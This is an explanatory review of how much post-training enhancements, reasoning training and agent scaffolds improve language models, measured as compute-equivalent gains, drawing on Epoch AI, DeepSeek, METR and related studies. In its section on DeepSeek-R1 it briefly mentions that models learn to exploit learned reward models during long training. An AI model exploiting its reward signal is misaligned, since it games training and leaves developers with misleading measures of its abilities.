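# Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of gains from post-training enhancements, checked against reasoning models

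## What the 2023 report measured and predicted

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, in stages. The first stage, historically the most expensive, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. All later training is called post-training. It consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Users and programmers can then improve the finished model's performance without more training, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine. Quantitative work on AI progress has dealt mostly with pre-training. It measures how fast developers add computing power ("compute") and data, and how much better algorithms reduce the need for both. *Algorithmic progress in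 language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers only pre-training, although the institute regards improvements made after pre-training as another key driver of performance.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published on 12 December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the gains from post-training enhancements. Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Jean-Stanislas Denain at UC Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos at Epoch AI, and Guillem Bas at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies global catastrophic risks. A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its initial training, whether or not it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The team concluded that most such techniques raise test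 scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Nine months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned in post-training to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and post-training and longer reasoning became main drivers of progress.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The report sorts the techniques into five partly overlapping categories. Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters (weights) to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Prompting enhancements change only the model's input text. In chain-of-thought prompting, a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning, or chain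 of thought, before giving a final answer.

Scaffolding enhancements are programs around a model that give it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. One example, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), has the model propose several next steps, try them out (for example, by running code it has written), reflect on what failed, and use the results to choose which branch to pursue. Solution-choice enhancements produce many candidate answers and pick one. For maths word problems, OpenAI researchers had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each problem. They fine-tuned another copy of the model as a verifier to rate whether each solution was correct, and the highest-rated solution became the answer. Majority voting is a simpler method that submits the most common final answer.

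Data enhancements improve the material used for fine-tuning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created the Minerva models by fine-tuning Google's PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, along with some general text. They kept the mathematical symbols and formatting that ordinary text cleaning tends to remove.

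### Converting test scores into training compute

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a general-knowledge quiz are not the same amount of progress, so scores alone cannot rank a calculator against a verifier. Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as the extra training compute that would have produced it. They defined this compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), without the enhancement.
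2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

If a plain model would need five times the compute to match the enhanced one, the CEG is 5. The definition assumes compute-optimal training throughout, meaning that the developer splits the compute between model size and quantity of data in the way that performs best.

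The four researchers estimated C′ from other people's published results, without running experiments, and used two methods. The first gives a lower bound. They looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller's. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-J, the model Toolformer was built on, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Schick and colleagues reported that Toolformer correctly completed 53.5% of the factual statements in one test, against 39.8% for GPT-3, and solved 40.4% of the problems in an arithmetic test, against 14.0%. GPT-3 scored lower despite using 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20.7 times the compute, so the CEG is above 20.

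The bound depends heavily on the task. With Wikipedia search, Toolformer scored 48.8% on trivia questions, well below GPT-3's 65.9%. But it beat OPT-66B, which used about seven times as much training compute, so the bound for question answering is 7. On questions in foreign languages, the translation tool gave no consistent advantage over plain GPT-J, so the CEG is about 1.

The other way is a point estimate from a fitted curve, and the report's example is a better method of training verifiers. A verifier usually learns from final answers alone, so training rewards it for approving solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers on judgments of every step instead. Davidson and colleagues read from the published graphs that this raised the share of problems solved on MATH, a benchmark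 of school competition mathematics, by about 8 percentage points. For verifiers trained without step-by-step feedback, they read scores of 52% with a small model and 72% with one that had roughly 200 times the pre-training compute. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a 20-point gain requires 200 times the compute, and an 8-point gain requires 200^(8/20), or about 8, times.

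That line passes through two points, but the report's appendix sets a minimum of three model sizes for fitting a curve. Also, in the small-scale runs that supplied the 8 points, Lightman and colleagues used a large verifier built on GPT-4 to label the steps, because human labels were too expensive. Part of the small verifier's gain therefore came from the labels of a much stronger model.

### Gains and costs

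Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5 on the benchmarks where they helped, and many had a CEG above 20. The table lists some of the estimates, along with the one-time compute for fine-tuning and the inference compute. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers a question or performs a task.

| Category | Technique | CEG | One-time cost (share of pre-training compute) | Inference compute (multiple of the original) |
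|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | above 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS | above 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | Verifier rating 100 solutions | above 26 on maths word problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution choice | Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | about 8 on MATH | about 0.001% | 1 |
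| Data | Minerva | about 5 on science and easier maths, above 67 on harder problems | about 10% | 1 |
| Data | Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-4's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used for pre-training. In the table, only Orca and Minerva took more than 1%. Minerva took the most, with its largest version using about 710,000 chip-hours on top of PaLM's 7.4 million. Inference compute varies more, from no change to over 100 times the original, and the techniques with the largest gains tend to need a lot of compute for either fine-tuning or inference. Neither measure includes human labour. At five seconds a label, the 800,000 step labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset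 would take over 1,100 hours, while the fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pre-training compute.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short web summary, gives the typical gain as 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. This version became widely known, and Leopold Aschenbrenner cited it in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his widely read 2024 forecast Situational Awareness, to support the view that "unhobbling" models after pre-training adds about as much as larger training runs or better algorithms. The phrase "relevant benchmarks" matters because an enhancement with a CEG of 20 on arithmetic may do nothing for translation, whereas extra pre-training tends to help with most tasks at once.

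### How far to trust the numbers

Davidson and colleagues devoted a section to how a CEG can mislead, and said they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. One problem is selection, because researchers with a new technique tend to test it where it works, and are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when it favours the technique. The report draws on one paper for each enhancement and keeps the highest ratio among the valid pairs of models on each benchmark. That is reasonable for lower bounds, since the highest bound is the most informative, but it cannot correct for benchmark results that the original researchers never published.

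A high CEG can also mean that extra compute doesn't help with the task. One example is the date questions in the Toolformer paper, such as "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?" Nobody can answer these without knowing today's date, so GPT-J got only 3.9% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 0.8%. Toolformer, which had a calendar, got 27.3%. A CEG "above 20" is correct here, but a model with a thousand times the compute and no calendar would presumably fail too.

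The report's fit implies that fine-tuning and majority voting improved Minerva's MATH score as much as a 1,200,000-fold increase in compute would have. The estimate is so high because plain PaLM improved little with scale on this benchmark. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported that PaLM scored 1.5% with 8 billion parameters and 8.8% with 540 billion, a gain of 7.3 points for 67 times the compute, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. The small Minerva model scored 25.4% with majority voting over 256 attempts, about 24 points above the small PaLM. At PaLM's rate, that gain would take six tenfold increases in compute, a factor of about a million. The report describes some of the figures from this fit as implausibly high and attributes them to the straight-line assumption. On two easier benchmarks, where scale did help PaLM, it estimates that the same fine-tuning and voting were equivalent to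 6-fold and 12-fold increases in compute.

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting had a different weakness. PaLM with 62 billion parameters and a chain of thought beat plain PaLM with 540 billion on two sets of maths word problems. Both models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differed by the same factor as their sizes, and the CEG is about 9. But 780 billion tokens was too little data for the larger model, so it was weaker than its training compute should have made it and easier to beat.

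In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from newer Anthropic models, which they expected to be better balanced. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets. On an eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without a chain of thought, so the formula returned a meaningless 0.05, even though a chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The seven datasets contain less mathematics and symbolic reasoning than the original tests did, so the drop could come from better-trained models or from less suitable questions, and the appendix's results are not enough to tell which. Either way, the estimate of "above 9" applies to arithmetic with PaLM, not to prompting in general.

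The estimates for Toolformer and Orca compare models from different families, with different designs and training data. Orca's CEG of 10 is based on its matching ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so the report places it between 4 and 24 times Orca's and takes a midpoint. The LATS figure also relies on outside guesses, in this case about how much more compute GPT-4 took than GPT-3.5.

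Finally, gains vary with scale. The CEG can be defined as the extra compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one, or as the compute an enhanced model saves in matching a plain one. Both definitions are equally sensible, but they give different values if an enhancement helps large models more than small ones. The report measures each gain at one model size and does not extrapolate to others. It gives no CEG for some scaffolds, because a language model without the scaffold cannot run a chemistry experiment, however much compute is used to train it.

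Epoch AI argued that uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate, which is only partly convincing. Averaging removes random errors, but not the upward bias in the CEG from selective benchmarks, the undertrained PaLM and tests that resist scaling. The lower bounds have the opposite effect, since the true values may be well above them. On balance, a CEG of 5 to 30 fairly describes what enhancements achieved on tasks that suited them, but is probably too high for an average task.

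### Claims that later evidence can check

The report's broadest prediction was that enhancements would continue to contribute significantly to model capabilities. On this view, GPT-4 or Llama 2 might become much more capable in certain areas with only minor changes to the underlying model. Davidson and colleagues wrote that enhancements can cheaply deliver improvements that would otherwise require 10 to 100 times as much pre-training, which is higher than the summary range of 5 to 30 times.

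Epoch AI also expected many actors to be able to use the techniques. It estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, the relative cost of some of the cheapest enhancements, is $5,000.

The highest gains in the survey all came from combining several techniques, as Minerva did with clean data and voting, but Epoch AI had reasons to doubt each of those numbers. It suspected diminishing returns, so that two enhancements with a CEG of 10 each would together be worth much less than 100 on the same task, but it lacked the data to test this.

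Epoch AI observed that larger models often benefit more from post-training enhancements. Chain-of-thought prompting generally helped big models most, and Schick and colleagues found that models below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most of the tools they tested. If the pattern held, new enhancements would start to work as models grew.

Some techniques had more room to improve than others, according to the report. Majority voting and best-of-n, in which a verifier or similar model picks the best of n attempts, might give only a one-time gain, because they are obvious ideas and there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. Tools, fine-tuning data, prompting and agent scaffolds seemed open to significant improvement, and synthetic data would become more useful as the models that write it improved.

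None of these claims includes a date, a probability or a rate of progress. The report listed the growth of the CEG over time as a question for future work, and said it was unclear how much total improvement was available.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the missing rate. The report, written for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, appeared on the Alignment Forum on 8 March 2024. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a leaked or openly released model might become as people added new techniques to it. They dated each enhancement, reduced its CEG to a guess for an "average task" (3 for chain of thought, a compromise between the old and new estimates), and combined the techniques within each category into a running total. They then ranked the five category totals from highest to lowest and, to represent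 diminishing returns, raised them to successively smaller powers (1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on) before multiplying them together.

Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about one order of magnitude a year. The estimate depended on a constant in the formula, which Epoch AI set at 0.6 by judgment. Setting it at 0.3 lowered the rate to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and setting it at 0.8 raised the rate to 1.6. The formula also gives a total that is hard to believe, a gain of roughly 45,000 from the category totals for late 2023. Epoch AI thought it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which by its reckoning capped the gain on that task below 10,000.

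Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the yearly figure too seriously. They mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to test how enhancements combine while holding the underlying model fixed. They had also come to doubt the CEG itself. They wrote that GPT-6 without internet access would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with internet access on tasks that require acting online, and that no multiple of training compute expresses this difference well. They recommended tracking raw performance instead for longer-term forecasts.

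## How much reasoning training gained, measured in training compute

OpenAI's o1 was the first big test of the 2023 report's expectation that enhancements would keep improving models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared o1 with the earlier GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the score rose from 50.6% to 77.3%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which GPT-4o already did well, it rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%. OpenAI credited the gains to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but said little about the procedure.

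### How reasoning training works

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, and turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero by repeating these steps 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions with answers that a program can check, and have the model write 16 attempts at each. An attempt consists of a chain of thought and a final answer.
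2. Score every attempt by fixed rules. It earns a reward if the mathematical result is right or the code passes its tests, and another for marking off the reasoning from the answer in the required format.
3. Compare each attempt with the others on the same question. Its "advantage" is its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model.

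Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0 (ignoring the format reward). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. So the training can help only if the base model already succeeds occasionally.

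DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning to copy. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% after several more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mainly to make its responses readable and helpful.

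Davidson and colleagues had surveyed several ingredients of reasoning training, including chain-of-thought prompting. Another was a 2022 technique in which a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model learned from the correct ones before repeating the process. They estimated that the technique had a CEG above 22 and used about 0.04% of the pre-training compute. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on checked solutions raised a small model's score from 7.5% to 38.2%, while fine-tuning on unchecked ones raised it only to 21.5%. The survey also covered InstructGPT, which used reinforcement learning with rewards from a model that predicted human ratings.

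The survey had no example of large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. R1-Zero learned from both its successes and its failures over about 5 million attempts. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them during long training. This restricts the method to problems with a reliable automatic check, and DeepSeek said that extending it to tasks such as writing was an open challenge.

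### Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which expresses the gain as a CEG. They fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that maps pre-training compute to benchmark score for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built on. The CEG is the compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, according to the curve, divided by the compute of the paired model.

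A sigmoid is more realistic than the straight lines behind the 2023 report's million-fold estimate for Minerva, because scores cannot pass 100%. But when scores are near 100%, a few more correct answers can change the CEG a lot. On a standard curve running from 0% to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 50% to 68%.

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high-effort setting had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for MATH level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice exams. They also tested other versions of o1, its successor o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The benchmark made a large difference even for a single model. With its largest thinking budget, Claude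 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

A tenfold gain lies within the 2023 summary range of 5 to 30, and Ho lists both figures in a table of software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). But the calculations differ too much to conclude from these numbers that reasoning training was a fairly typical enhancement. Most of the 2023 figures are lower bounds from the most favourable valid pair of models, whereas Ho and Berg made central estimates from a fitted curve. Many of the 2023 comparisons also started from plain pre-trained models, while GPT-4o was already a chat model with instruction tuning and could write out its reasoning. If enhancements have diminishing returns, as Davidson and colleagues suspected, a further tenfold gain on GPT-4o is a bigger achievement than a tenfold gain on a plain pre-trained model.

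Reasoning training also helped with more kinds of task than most of the techniques in the 2023 survey. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. Because this comparison used raw scores, it doesn't establish a tenfold CEG on all those benchmarks.

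Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photos were taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suspected that such tasks are harder to check automatically and that developers had worked on them less. They acknowledged two exceptions, which were that reasoning models did better on VPCT, another benchmark that involves images, and that some of them beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers. The 10% figure may also be too low for everyday work, since benchmarks tend to consist of closed, easily checked questions that suit this kind of training.

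The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The Claude comparison relies on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the upgrade may have included more than reasoning training. Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit a curve for DeepSeek's models. Those models look like a cleaner case, though DeepSeek had partly trained V3, its ordinary chat model, on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

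Ho and Berg's curve also attributes all of the newer GPT models' improvement to compute, although those models had better data and algorithms too. This makes extra compute look more productive than it was, so the CEG comes out too low. The sparse data, possible leaks of test questions into training sets and uncertain pairs could bias the result in either direction. The evidence supports a gain of roughly an order of magnitude on mathematics and science questions, but not a much more precise estimate.

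### Training or longer thinking

A reasoning model writes far more than an ordinary one before it answers. The CEG counts only training compute, so it includes the benefit of this extra writing but not the compute it uses. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking" using the same weights. They attributed its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off to training, and the further improvement with it on to longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

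The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, objected that the split gives training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a longer chain of thought than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Ord used the same Epoch AI data to compare the models at equal token counts. On MATH level 5, the newer model's scores at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of token count. Ord extended this line back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token count, where it was 6 percentage points above that model's actual score, and credited those 6 points to training. Using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain of 34 points.

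| Benchmark | Gain at equal token count (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The slope of Ord's line explains part of the disagreement. If 30 times as many tokens add 28 points on MATH, each doubling adds 28 × log 2 / log 30, or about 5.7 points. By Ho and Berg's count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would add roughly 6 to 9 points on this line. Ho and Berg's method would attribute those points to training, while Ord's would attribute them to longer thinking. Ho and Berg also divided up a multiple of compute, whereas Ord divided up percentage points.

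Ord studied only one pair of models, and his straight-line fits cannot hold near 100%. He reported that with S-shaped curves for Mock AIME, training still accounted for much the smaller share of the gain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improvements other than reasoning training, the share due to reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller.

Ord's figures are most useful for working out who pays for the gain. The developer pays for training once, while someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model is used. The figures are less useful for working out what caused the gain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have made poor use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord wrote that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning productively. R1-Zero shows how hard it is to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer responses. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum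 response length after 8,200 training steps, both response length and scores jumped.

A fuller test would also give the base model a large inference budget. Studies reviewed in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) have done this by drawing many samples. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models do better when each model gets a few attempts, but that base models close much of the gap when they get many attempts and only one has to be correct. That measure assumes there is a way to recognise the correct attempt, which users often lack. Karan and Du (2025) avoided this problem with a better method of sampling from base models, which came close to reasoning models or beat them on several benchmarks without any further training. However, another team found that models given prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks that the base model failed even with many samples.

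The last finding matters for the discussion that followed Ord's second essay, *How well does RL scale*, later in October 2025. One commenter argued that the point of reinforcement learning is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping, so that a newer model with a large thinking budget can do things an older one cannot do with any budget. Ord agreed about the effect but said his claim was that users would still have to pay for the longer thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly accepted that the gains come largely with longer chains of thought, and added that reinforcement learning had made some new tasks possible, often ones that inherently take more steps. On this evidence, most of the early improvement in scores required longer thinking, but a good part of it would not have been possible without the training.

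### A jump and a steeper trend

Ho and Berg's CEG describes a single improvement, such as a better tool added to a finished model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the pace of progress afterwards, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; the time horizon from the evaluator METR, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time; and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

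Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines best described the other three, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for ordinary models.

A fixed CEG can describe the initial jump in scores but not the faster progress that follows. Suppose that ordinary models gain g points a year on some index, and that reasoning models start J points ahead and gain kg points a year. After t years their lead is J + (k − 1)gt. If k is 1, the lead stays at J, and one multiplier may be enough. If k is 2 or 3, the lead grows by g or 2g points a year, so an estimate based on o1 is of little use for reasoning models two years later.

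Epoch AI could not attribute the whole change to reasoning training. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible or hidden reasoning at about the same time, and several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well. The three measures on which progress sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which developers train models. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

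There are independent reasons to expect the gain to grow. Developers can vary the amount of reasoning training a model receives, while most techniques in the 2023 survey, apart from majority voting, were either used or not. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so any CEG for the method depends on the amount of each. The benefit of more thinking eventually levels off. *The Reasoning Tax*, a 2026 analysis of what reasoning tokens cost, found that higher effort settings often improve accuracy only slightly.

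The gain also seems to depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where the researchers could control every stage of training. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, and it rose faster for models with more pre-training. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

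Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text. Versions with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result agrees with the 2023 report's observation that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. It also fits how reinforcement learning works, since a stronger model solves more of the hard questions and so has more correct answers to learn from.

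Researchers have measured how the gain from a better algorithm depends on compute in pre-training. According to results that Ho discusses, switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 in small experiments with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by about 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that no study has produced such a function for reasoning training. It would need at least three inputs: pre-training compute, reinforcement-learning compute and the number of tokens the model may use. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page still listed only one estimate of the gain from reasoning models, Ho and Berg's study, which covers the first generation.

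## What tests of scaffolds, prompts and search methods found

Comparisons of o1 or R1 with older models mix the effects of several changes. A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only the scaffold, prompt or search method. Davidson and colleagues asked for controlled experiments of this kind, on benchmarks chosen in advance. For agent tasks, they suggested comparing scaffolds with one another.

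### METR's two studies

In March 2024 METR published an early test with 195 tasks, including building a small web server, repairing a broken one and answering hard science questions with web access. METR first ran a simple agent on successive versions of GPT-4, then improved the agent while keeping the last version of the model.

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% for the raw pre-trained model to 30% for the June 2023 release. METR then adjusted the prompts, added better tools and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. The full agent, which generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one the reward model rated highest, reached 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each had a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

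These gains can be roughly converted to training compute. OpenAI's post-training improved scores about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the full agent. Davidson and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which would give OpenAI's post-training a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10 on these tasks. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and 10 times as much compute adds 26 points, the 8 points from the better agent correspond to a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2.

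The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 38% may also be lower than what was possible, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques. It could not try LATS, the tree-search scaffold from the 2023 survey, because LATS needs feedback on repeated submissions and the tasks allowed only one. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model, so a scaffold can also lower performance.

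In February 2026 METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, beat ReAct and Triframe, the scaffolds METR uses for its time-horizon measurements. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

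METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, or resampling the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. The setting may have put the commercial products at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively and METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. Each product was also compared with a strong scaffold. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

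### Larger differences on other benchmarks

The same combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code did far better than its rivals on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The benchmark is one of nine in a Princeton project that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes. The project runs many models with standard scaffolds, because earlier evaluations had rarely used the same scaffold for more than a few models. Its pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list these results:

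| Scaffold around Opus 4.5 | Accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent, the project's general-purpose scaffold | 33.3% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent, built for this benchmark | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

*CORE-Bench is solved* (Sayash Kapoor, 2025) recounts that the project had already published the CORE-Agent result when researcher Nicholas Carlini reported a much higher score with Claude Code. The team checked his result over three days, found that correcting a few grading errors widened Claude Code's lead, and declared the benchmark solved. For about a week, the leaderboard had greatly understated what Opus 4.5 could do.

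In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models. For each scaffold, they plotted the lowest cost at which any run reached a given accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The saving for any single model may be different, because the cheapest runs with two scaffolds may use different models. In the table, switching Opus 4.5 from the general-purpose scaffold to Claude Code cut the cost by only a third, though it more than doubled the accuracy.

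The effect also depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the model rankings under the two GAIA scaffolds was only 0.17, which means that roughly 58% of model pairs, or (1 + 0.17)/2, kept their order when the scaffold changed.

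Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after allowing for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. This result is less secure, because most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which examines 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard, notes that many combinations of model and scaffold are missing and the data only partly separate their effects.

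In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), independent researcher Jason Starace avoided the problem of missing combinations by running a controlled experiment. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, divides the work among three roles played by the same model. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh session.

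The largest difference was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. These scores leave out attempts that a software fault in Anthropic's interface cut short. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The 28-point gap is right if the interrupted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, and the 14-point gap is right if they would all have failed, so the true gap probably lies between the two.

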